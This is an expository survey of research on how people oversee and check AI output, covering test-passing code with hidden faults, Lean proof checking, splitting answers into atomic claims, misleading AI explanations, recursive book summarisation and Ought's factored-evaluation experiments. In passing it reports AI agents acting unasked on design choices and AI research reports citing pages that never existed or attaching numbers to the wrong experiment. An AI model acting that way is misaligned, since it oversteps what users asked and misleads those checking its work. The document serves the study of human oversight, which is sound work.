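VibeTrace lets a user return to any earlier action and continue from there on a new branch. One user asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose a visual style without asking him. He went back to just before the agent started building and told it to ask about the design first. This kept their earlier discussion of the features, which he would have lost by starting over.

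HANSEL allows a similar repair on a live web page. If the agent has searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can change the location and keep the agent's other search settings. Neither study measured how much work these repairs save compared with restarting the task.

#### When the tests pass

Automatic tests can also give people too much confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a fault those tests did not cover. The instructions had warned that the tests checked only basic functions.

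People fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Seeing a failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

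Some professional developers take similar shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

### Leaving the steps to a proof checker

In mathematics, software can guarantee that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. People or AI models write the proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, readers need to trust only this kernel, and they can choose between several independent ones. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the benefit to mathematicians as less repeated checking by hand.

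People still have to check the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but that statement may not be what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0 when computed with them, and a formula copied from a paper can mean something different in Lean.

Mathematicians divided work this way before AI could write long proofs. In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem he thought might be his most important so far. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), before the group worked through the steps, Johan Commelin wrote the statement of the theorem in Lean, then brought in more mathematicians, who identified the intermediate results they would need.

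With AI-written proofs, the saving can be dramatic. One mathematician received a 12-page PDF of AI-generated mathematics, refused to read it and asked for a Lean version instead. Four hours later, the sender returned with a file of 1,076 lines that Anthropic's Fable model had written. The mathematician first made sure that the code would do nothing harmful, such as deleting files. It then took less than five minutes to confirm three things:

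- The statement used only concepts from mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The statement matched the sender's claim, which was that a counterexample existed.
- The file compiled, so Lean had accepted the proof.

The check was quick because mathematicians already trust mathlib's definitions. If a proof introduces its own definitions, the checker has to read every one that the statement depends on, which may be too much for someone outside the field. In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) noted that people on social media often recommend Lean to outsiders who want to show that their proofs are correct, and argued that these outsiders need good guidance.

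Few other kinds of answer can be stated this precisely. For example, a person has to decide whether sub-brands count as Nivea products before anyone can prove which Nivea products have the highest ratings.

Lean also makes it easier to redo a proof after a change. The mathematician Terence Tao has described a project that had proved a result with the constant 12 when a new paper improved the constant to 11. With Lean, he explained, one can change the number in the main theorem and rerun the checker. About 90% of the thousands of lines still worked, and people only had to look at the rest.

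## Checking a factual answer claim by claim

To check most factual answers, a person has to compare each statement with a source outside the answer, such as a company's accounts or a news article, and often has to find the right passage first. Exact rules like those Lean applies to proofs can't settle most of these answers.

Suppose someone asks a model how a ferry company is doing and what will happen to its fares in 2026. The model's answer (invented here) mentions a plan to replace two old boats, then continues:

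> Calder Ferries deserves more attention than it gets. It carried 1.2 million passengers in 2024, more than any other operator in the county. It has never cancelled a sailing because of staff shortages. The board approved the plan in March, so fares will rise by 6%.

The checker first picks out the sentences she can check. She leaves out the opening sentence because it is an opinion. She divides the other three into atomic claims and adds, in square brackets, whatever each claim needs to make sense alone. Then she looks for evidence on each claim and gives it a verdict.

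| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Calder Ferries carried 1.2 million passengers in 2024. | Annual report: 1.02 million | Wrong |
| Calder Ferries carried more passengers [in 2024] than any other operator in the county. | County statistics: the next largest carried 0.9 million | Supported |
| Calder Ferries has never cancelled a sailing because of staff shortages. | Company log since 2015: 14 cancellations, all for bad weather or engine trouble | Partly supported |
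| The board [of Calder Ferries] approved the plan [to replace two boats] in March [2026]. | Board minutes | Supported |
| Fares [on Calder Ferries] will rise by 6% [in 2026]. | Fare notice | Supported |
| Fares will rise because of the plan [to replace two boats]. | Fare notice: the rise covers higher fuel costs | Wrong |

If she cuts the claim about staff shortages too small, it becomes "Calder Ferries has never cancelled a sailing." That is false, since the log lists 14 cancellations, and it isn't in the model's answer. Nobody can judge "The board approved the plan in March" on its own, because it doesn't identify the board, the plan or the year.

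Finally, she corrects the text: "Calder Ferries carried 1.02 million passengers in 2024, more than any other operator in the county. It has not cancelled a sailing because of staff shortages since at least 2015. The board approved the plan to replace two boats in March, and fares will rise by 6% to cover higher fuel costs." She also has to recheck the ranking, because it depends on the corrected figure. If another operator had carried 1.1 million passengers, the ranking would have been consistent with the model's figure of 1.2 million but not with the true one.

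### Counting the supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this kind of checking into a score for language models. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and compared the results with Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too large to judge, since 40% of ChatGPT's mixed supported and unsupported information. A language model therefore proposed a list of atomic facts for each biography, one person revised the list, and another looked up each fact. The score of an answer y is

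f(y) = (facts in y that the source supports) / (all facts in y)

The ferry paragraph would score 3/6, or 50%, if a partly supported claim counts as unsupported. In the study, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

Those systems are long out of date, but the study also recorded how much work the checking took. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on the system, and cost $4 to check. Two people labelled the same facts in a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of them. Facts near the end of a biography were wrong more often than facts near the beginning, so a checker who stops halfway may miss the half with more errors. PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not help show whether a sentence was supported.

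The score weights every fact equally and does not account for omissions. One biography of Mary I of England was accurate but did not explain how she got back into the line of succession.

Models can do much of the splitting. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared how ChatGPT and people split 277 sentences into claims. They produced the same number of claims for 211 sentences, while ChatGPT produced more for 48 and fewer for 18.

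### How much context to restore

A claim can look complete but lack a detail needed to check it. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text that credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim identifies her only by name, evidence about a different Ann Jansson may seem to confirm it. Adding "a Swedish footballer" to the claim prevents the mix-up.

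Her date of birth and her club would identify her too, but then the evidence would have to confirm those details as well, and few articles about the medal would mention them. Gunjal and Durrett therefore want claims that stand alone with as little added as possible. If M is the set of wordings that make a claim clear on its own, and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support the wording m, the best choice is

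m* = argmax |E(m)|, for m in M

In other words, the checker should use the clear wording that the most sources could confirm.

Adding too much context to a claim also makes an error harder to locate. Suppose an atomic claim gives an album's release date as 2018, and someone expands it to "The compilation album was released in 2018." If a source gives that date but doesn't describe the album as a compilation, a checker may reject the claim even though the date is right. Gunjal and Durrett tested how often this could happen by generating source articles that left out one of the added details. A simple prompt for adding context changed 13.4% of claims from supported to unsupported, and a stricter prompt changed 3.9%. They read these cases and attributed 72.5% and 43.8% of them to excess detail, or about 10% and 2% of all claims. They designed the articles to expose the problem, so it is probably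 rarer with real sources.

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) argue that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. Their example is a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. Someone who checks the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" without that context might find that he opposes regulating AI and wrongly mark the claim as false.

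Their tool, Claimify, follows much the same steps as the checker in the ferry example. It removes opinions, resolves ambiguous wording and then writes the claims, with inferred context in brackets so readers can see what the tool added. If the surrounding text doesn't make a sentence's meaning clear, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside. A person should read the sentences it sets aside, because they may also contain clear statements that are false.

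Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using a language model for most of the judging. They found that 99.0% of the claims it extracted followed from the original text, and that these claims covered 87.6% of the checkable details. Claims from another method, VeriScore, followed from the text just as often but covered only 56.1% of those details. Someone who checked every claim VeriScore extracted could therefore still miss about 44% of the checkable details.

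Even with Claimify, restoring the missing context changed the automatic verdict for 11.5% of claims. Some of these verdicts may have changed because the longer claim led to different search results.

### When splitting helps automatic checkers

Researchers have mostly tested claim splitting with software as the checker. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that it tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. They used claims from Wikipedia and measured balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. With FActScore's splitting method, a weak checker's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 56.9%, while a stronger one's fell from 80.0% to 71.1%.

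They explain this with a simple model. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k. Splitting lowers the complexity from k₀ to k₁, but it raises the rate of other errors from e to E, because the checker has to search for evidence several times and the split itself may be faulty. Splitting helps if

A(k₁)·(1 − E) > A(k₀)·(1 − e)

As an example with invented numbers, let e be 5% and E be 15%. A weak checker might be right 60% of the time on whole texts and 80% of the time on single claims. Splitting then raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong checker is right 88% of the time on whole texts and 92% of the time on single claims, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from about 84% to 78%.

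Splitting should help more with longer texts, since they have more complexity to remove. When Hu and colleagues put the preceding sentences back in front of each Wikipedia claim, splitting no longer hurt the stronger checker, but its accuracy was only about 56% with or without splitting. In another test, they varied both the length of the text and the number of claims, and got the best results with no more claims than sentences in the text. That is a much coarser split than one fact per claim.

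Hu and colleagues also looked at cases where splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The splits had left out details or logical links, used vague words such as "this event", repeated trivial facts, or changed the meaning. In one test, asking a model to look for these faults and revise the split raised the accuracy of a checker based on GPT-4o-mini from 57.9% to 67.0%, only slightly better than the 65.3% it achieved without splitting.

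Other studies give similarly mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, although checking the smaller claims took two to four times as much time and money. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each small claim came with its own evidence. Giving every claim the same evidence for the whole statement sometimes made the results worse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a small model to choose how finely to split for a particular automatic checker.

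None of this shows what people need. A person may remember the whole paragraph while looking up one claim and can notice when a claim has lost a qualifier, but people, unlike software, also get tired.

### What small claims do for people

Krishna and colleagues found that checkers agreed more closely when they marked single clauses, which is the best evidence that small units help people. The typical spread between checkers fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 for summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of medical papers. Marking only half the clauses increased the spread by 30% to 40%.

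They also timed people checking 100 clauses from story summaries, half of which contained a planted error. Without help, people judged 93% of the clauses correctly and took a median of 41 seconds each. The first five clauses took 116 seconds each because people were still getting to know the story. Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source cut the time for those first clauses to 85 seconds each when software chose the sentences and 60 seconds when the researchers did. Over the whole task, though, the highlights saved almost no time and didn't improve accuracy. Nearly all the checkers thought they had to read the entire source first.

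Reading a novel to check a summary of it takes many hours, so in *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read the books. Five models summarised each of 26 recent novels. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, with instructions to keep the time, place and cause in each claim wherever possible. The readers judged each claim, explained their verdicts and quoted evidence from the book.

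Checking all five summaries of a book took about 11 hours, or more than five minutes per claim, even though the checkers already knew the plot and had the text in front of them. They spent part of this time finding quotations. One reader could tell right away whether a claim about a book's themes was true, but had trouble finding a passage that proved it.

About half of the 205 false claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. One of them, from a summary, was that a woman's abusive former boyfriend became a suspect because the murders were so meticulous. He actually became a suspect because he had abused her. Checking separately that he became a suspect and that the murders were meticulous would have missed the mistake, since both are true.

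Readers also commented on each summary as a whole, often complaining about missing events and themes. Neither study compared people's accuracy on the same text with and without splitting.

### When explanations mislead checkers

Looking up evidence takes most of the effort, so people may want a model to do it and explain what it found. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 80 online workers. Each judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to check. Accuracy was 59% with only the claim, 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia, and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT. Judging a claim took 1.0 minutes with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages.

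The averages don't show what happened when ChatGPT was wrong, so the table below splits the claims by whether its explanation gave the right verdict. The same split is used for people who never saw the explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
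| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People shown a wrong explanation from ChatGPT did worse than people given no help. Showing them the passages as well took 2.7 minutes and did not significantly reduce this harm. Showing arguments for both sides did reduce it, but people then did worse on the claims that ChatGPT had got right. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by always accepting them than by reading its explanations. Current models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot.

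#### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined which parts of an AI's help are useful. People judged sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The study's AI assistant divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave verdicts. On 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time.

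But a majority vote of several people was more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and people's votes elsewhere raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups different parts of the assistant's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help. People who also saw the list of claims with the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right about 85% of the time where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. The quotations alone improved accuracy where the AI was right and did not reduce it where the AI was wrong.

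No group saw only the list of claims, so the experiment can't show whether splitting a sentence by itself helps people. The harm seems to come from adding a verdict to the reasoning or to a confidence score. A tool could therefore give people the claims and the evidence and leave the verdicts to them.

Having people who saw quotations judge the difficult sentences raised overall accuracy further, from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of this gain, because the votes with quotations came from a later round and many of those people may have done similar work before. Practice clearly mattered by the final round, when individuals without help were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. In that round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate.

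Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a follow-up with a wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on factual questions, reasoning problems and examples of AI misbehaviour. In one version, Gemini divided the judging into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Accuracy, based on a vote of three people, rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong alone.

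A human checker is most useful on those questions. Shi and colleagues suggest that the drop may have happened because people changed Gemini's answers too rarely. On one set of factual questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The researchers warn that they did not run a controlled experiment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

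### Checking research reports written by AI

AI research tools now search the web and write long reports with dozens of citations. *DeepFact* (2026) tested how well specialists with PhD-level knowledge of the subject could check such reports. They judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly. Checking was slower and less reliable even when a report was only slightly outside a specialist's own area. For example, an expert on training language models by reinforcement learning had trouble with a report on systems that retrieve documents, and vice versa. Some claims could take hours to check.

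Checking easier material also takes time. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, the study of news articles, people gave an average of six verdicts in 24 minutes. At four minutes a verdict, a report with 200 claims would take more than 13 hours to check. In about 11% of their verdicts, people said they could not verify the claim.

Citations should speed this up by telling the checker where to look, but they are often wrong. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written investment research could not be verified from their citations. One report said Britain's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a takeover but cited a web page that had never existed.

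The takeover example shows why a checker needs to record two verdicts, one on whether the cited source supports the claim and another on whether the claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026) includes this in its instructions for an automatic checker. Under these instructions, a source that supports only part of a claim counts as partial support, and a source the checker could not open does not count as evidence against the claim.

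Numbers need particular care. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by nine AI research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real results that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. This kind of mistake is easy to miss. If Calder Ferries had carried 1.2 million passengers in 2023, a checker who searched its annual report for "1.2 million" would find the figure and might accept it for 2024. The checker has to confirm what the number refers to as well as whether it appears in the source.

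A claim may be true even if a checker can't confirm it. The study's software could trace some numbers to their source with high precision, but most of the claims it failed to confirm were traceable too. In 13 of 37 sampled failures, the software had found the right result but scored the match just below its threshold because the sentence reported several numbers at once. A checker should therefore mark an unconfirmed claim as unverified and look again before deleting it from the report.

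## Judging a part without seeing the whole

The checker of the ferry answer could reread the whole paragraph whenever a claim puzzled her. In a stricter form of decomposition, each checker sees only one part, perhaps with a short summary of what came before. Researchers study this form because some material is too long for anyone to read in full. It is also a severe test of decomposition, since a checker can't make up for a bad split by reading the other parts.

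### Summarising books passage by passage

OpenAI used this approach to train a model to summarise novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, started from GPT-3, which could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, while the books averaged more than 100,000. Their method builds a tree of summaries:

1. Software cuts the book into about 200 passages, and the model summarises each one.
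2. The model joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and summarises each group, which leaves about 20 summaries.
3. It repeats this with groups of up to eight until it has one summary of the book, usually after two more rounds.

To train the model, people wrote summaries and chose the better one from pairs of the model's summaries. They judged each summary only against its direct input. Above the lowest level, this input was a series of shorter summaries by a model, so people could judge a summary of several chapters without reading the book.

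This saved a lot of time. People took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it, together over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. In the time they spent on 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries out of 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. Some summaries written by people got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average.

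#### How the errors add up

Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues explain that the final summary contains the errors from every earlier step. Suppose a passage summary leaves out a letter that decides the plot. The person judging the next summary compares it with a text that doesn't mention the letter, so she can't tell that it's missing. If each of four steps kept 80% of the important details (an invented figure), the final summary would contain only 41% of them, even though each checker saw a summary that kept most of the important details in its source.

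Checkers also agreed less when they found the input summaries less coherent. The people judging the upper levels therefore worked from worse summaries and gave less reliable verdicts. This may be one reason training on the whole tree worked no better than training on its first branch, though Wu and colleagues could not fully explain the result.

Some mistakes came from splitting the text into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. He wants a dance, as the chapter makes clear, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A checker with the same passage would have had little reason to object. Summaries also lose details when no single passage shows that they matter, such as a clue in a mystery or a resentment that builds up through small remarks. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*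 left out that he became president.

#### Models that can read the whole book

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the original text when a summary confused them. They decided against it because their models could take in so little text, and because it would have made the task harder for people and the software more complicated.

Many current models can process a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the tree to write a summary, and they have enough context to identify that the heroine's suitor wants a dance. But people don't read any faster than in 2021, and the readers in Kim and colleagues' study needed hours to check summaries of novels they already knew. The tree used to make up for the limits of both the model and the checker, but now it mainly helps the checker.

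A model that has read the book can also give the checker some of the missing context. She could ask what "her hand" refers to and read the lines that the model quotes. *PlaylistEval* (2026) uses a similar method for videos that are too long to watch. A model picks out the key moments for each part of a question and each sentence of an answer, and people then choose between two answers. The workers' median times ranged from 7 to 11 minutes. But they will probably miss a mistake if the model leaves out the scene that reveals it.

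### What people miss without context

Research on translation shows that people can miss differences in quality when they judge sentences in isolation. In 2018, one evaluation found no significant difference in quality between machine and professional human translations of Chinese news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), and raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents than when they saw single sentences. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), raters found the human translations significantly more accurate only when they had the full documents.

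A translation might call the same official a minister in one sentence and a priest in the next, and each sentence could look fine alone. Läubli and colleagues argue that such errors matter more as machine translation improves, because errors visible in a single sentence become rarer. If the same happens with other kinds of answer, checking isolated parts will find a smaller share of the mistakes as models get better.

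Context doesn't necessarily slow people down. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), people spent 76 seconds on each segment when they saw it alone and 61 seconds when they saw the document around it. But they took only 56 seconds when the surrounding text was incoherent, so they may have used the context to finish faster rather than to look for more errors.

#### Giving people an overview

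In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) tried to give people the context they needed without making them read everything. Online workers rated the importance of each scene in a short story and a 104-minute film. In the story, two police officers enter a burning flat and touch the same man. One says his skin was warm and the other says it was cold, which matters because their superiors suspect them of leaving him to die. They disagree because the first had just been handling snow and the second had touched a hot wall. A worker who saw only the scene with the snow could not know that it helps to solve the case.

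One group of workers built a tree of summaries, much like the one for books. A second group then worked down from the top. They read the summaries above each part of the tree before rating that part. Verroios and Bernstein adjusted the ratings so that no scene could score higher than the section it belonged to:

score of a scene = (its rating / the highest rating that worker gave in the section) × score of the section

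For example, if a section scores 0.5 and a worker rates its three scenes 3, 3 and 6, the scenes score 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

The researchers compared the results with rankings by experienced reviewers. Workers who used the tree did nearly as well as workers who had seen everything, and much better than workers who had seen only four consecutive scenes. Collecting more ratings did not help those who had seen only four scenes of the film. For the story, the top summary alone was about as useful as the whole tree, but the film's top summary left out too much.

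The tree cost $210 for the film, compared with $60 for ratings from people who saw four scenes and $80 for ratings from people who watched the whole film. It would make sense only for material that is too long for one person to get through. The workers were rating importance, so the study doesn't show that summaries help people find errors.

#### How much to show

In *Dropping the Baton?* (2019), Li, Manns and colleagues varied how much material each person saw. Online workers tried to identify the target of a fictional terrorist attack from 15 documents, ten of them relevant. One group chose the relevant documents, the next extracted important information from them, and others put the evidence together.

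| Documents per worker at the start | Relevant documents kept (of 10) | Irrelevant documents kept (of 5) | Pieces of information extracted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| 15 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The target was the New York Stock Exchange. People who saw one document at a time discarded the document about it because they couldn't see how it related to the others. People who saw more documents kept it, but nobody extracted any information about the exchange in the next step, so every version failed. People who had all the documents at this step ignored five of the relevant ones.

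Most workers assumed the results they received from earlier workers were correct. They sometimes dropped irrelevant material because they had no use for it, but they couldn't recover a document someone had already thrown away.

### Ought's first experiments

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions to try out factored cognition, in which each person sees only a little of the problem. Each session had 7 to 10 people, who used software called Mosaic. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each person worked on one question or subquestion at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or break it down further.

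Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The groups solved only a few of the problems within their sessions, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. The time limit also made people rush, and Ought came to prefer limiting how many characters they could read and write.

In a second experiment, Relay, people took turns on mathematical programming puzzles. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to the next. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four.

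This low success rate has several possible explanations. Fifteen problems had fewer than five attempts, which is less than 50 minutes of work, and some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone. Participants also inherited bugs from strangers whose work they couldn't easily trust. It seemed to help when they spent part of their turn preparing for the next person, for instance by restating the problem more simply or writing a test for one piece of the solution. Ought treated both experiments as practice in running such studies and drew no firm conclusion from them.

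In 2019, Ought switched from producing answers to judging them. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game about music reviews in which a judge could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to mislead her. She could ask up to six questions before choosing between their answers. For each question, a different judge decided which expert's reply to believe, and that judge could ask further questions. Nobody could fake a quotation from the review.

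Ought failed to show that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. The trees of questions also became very large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, so Ought decided to have several people answer each one.

### Factored evaluation of film reviews

For its next test, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought used short arguments that experts had written in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. One claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second expert chose quotations from the review to rebut each step of the argument.

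Each case came in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations.

In factored evaluation, different people judge the steps of an argument without seeing the other steps. At depth 2, some judges saw one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. None of them saw the full review. Arguments at this depth had 4.2 steps on average.

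Ought combined the verdicts with a weakest-link rule, which accepts the main claim only if judges have accepted every step.

### What the weakest-link rule does to errors

The rule makes sense because an argument can fail at any step, but it also adds up the judges' mistakes. Suppose one judge looks at each step, and the judges make their mistakes independently. They accept a sound step with probability a and a faulty step with probability b. For an argument of n steps:

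chance of accepting a sound argument = aⁿ

chance of accepting an argument with one faulty step = aⁿ⁻¹ × b

Suppose judges accept a sound step 90% of the time (a) and a faulty step 40% of the time (b). A sound argument with five steps then passes 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, and one with a single faulty step passes 0.9⁴ × 0.4, or 26%, of the time. So judges who are fairly good at assessing each step still reject about two in five sound arguments and accept about a quarter of the unsound ones.

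Longer arguments pass less often, whether sound or unsound. With 20 steps, the sound argument passes 12% of the time and the unsound one 5%. The sound argument is still 2.25 times as likely to pass, because a/b hasn't changed.

Splitting an argument into more steps gives judges more chances to reject a sound one. If five steps are divided into 20, judges have to accept each sound step 97.4% of the time, up from 90%, to keep passing 59% of sound arguments. Smaller steps help only if they are that much easier to judge, or if judges become much better at catching the faulty step in an unsound argument.

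The calculation also assumes that judges' mistakes on different steps are unrelated. If the same confusing phrase appears throughout an argument, judges may reject several sound steps for the same reason. Sound arguments would then pass more than 59% of the time, because the mistakes would be concentrated in fewer of them.

### What pooling several judges changes

One remedy is to give each step to several people and combine their verdicts. The table below uses the same five-step arguments and assumes that people judging the same step also make mistakes independently of each other.

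| Judges per step | The step fails if | Sound argument passes | Argument with one faulty step passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the judge rejects it | 59% | 26% |
| 3 | at least one rejects it | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | at least two reject it | 87% | 31% |
| 9 | at least five reject it | over 99% | 27% |
| 9 | at least four reject it | 96% | 10% |
| 9 | at least three reject it | 76% | 2% |

A majority vote almost eliminates accidental rejections of sound steps. It helps much less with catching the faulty step, which three judges catch 65% of the time and nine catch 73%. The unsound argument passes slightly more often with three judges than with one, because a single judge sometimes rejects it by wrongly rejecting one of its sound steps.

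With nine judges for each step, it is better to let a minority reject it. If four rejections are enough, most sound arguments pass and only a tenth of the unsound ones do. But an argument of five steps then takes 45 judgements. Whoever sets the rule must also test the judges on arguments whose soundness is already known, to learn how often they reject sound and faulty steps.

Pooling judgments can't correct a mistake that most judges make. If each judge catches a faulty step only 40% of the time, a majority of nine catches it 27% of the time. This may be why extra ratings didn't help the workers who had seen only four scenes of the film, since they all lacked the same information.

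#### Ought's version

Ought's judges gave probabilities for each step. Ought accepted a step if a chosen percentile of those probabilities was above a chosen threshold. A low percentile gives more weight to the most doubtful judges.

Suppose four judges put the probability that a subclaim is true at 20%, 64%, 70% and 90%. The table shows the results of applying three pairs of settings that Ought reported to these estimates, and the accuracy of each pair in the experiment at depth 2.

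| Percentile | Threshold | Result for the four judges | Verdict on the step | Accuracy in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 21% | reject | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 53% | accept | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 67% | reject | 55% |

### What the test found

Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 trees of claims, 24 with a true main claim and 25 with a false one. At least four people judged each step. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims, provided that more than 80% of all accepted claims were true.

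| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The rows for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, so they presumably include two trees that Ought left out of the rest of its analysis.

People couldn't guess the answers from the claims alone. At depth 0 their median estimate was 50%, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 claims right. So the evidence in the trees seems to have helped, but the gain from depth 0 to depth 2 is small for an experiment of this size. Treating the two sets of verdicts as independent gives a 95% range from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of 33. Even this range overstates how certain the result is, because Ought chose the settings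 after seeing the data. Depth 2 was not clearly better than depth 1, although its judges sometimes saw more text.

The settings chosen for depth 2 nearly give every judge a veto. The 1st percentile of a handful of judgements is almost the same as the lowest one, so a single person who rated a step below about 23% could cause the method to reject the whole claim. Each tree had about 32 judgements, so there were many chances for this to happen. This helps explain why the method rejected 14 of the 24 true claims while accepting only one false one. A step with more judges was also more likely to fail, and Ought did not keep the number of judges the same for every step.

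The judges disagreed widely, so the results depended heavily on the settings. They also tended to believe what they read. Most false claims and subclaims got an average estimate above 50%, so Ought would have accepted many more false claims if it had averaged the judgements.

#### Why judges accepted false claims

Ought studied the mistakes by examining nine false claims that passed when it used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. In eight of them, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing.

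One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. None of the subclaims showed that he was glad about this, and his excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The claim seemed to follow because the subclaims mentioned both the film's politics and his excitement that the film was spreading. The second expert could rebut a step only with quotations, which can't show that evidence is missing.

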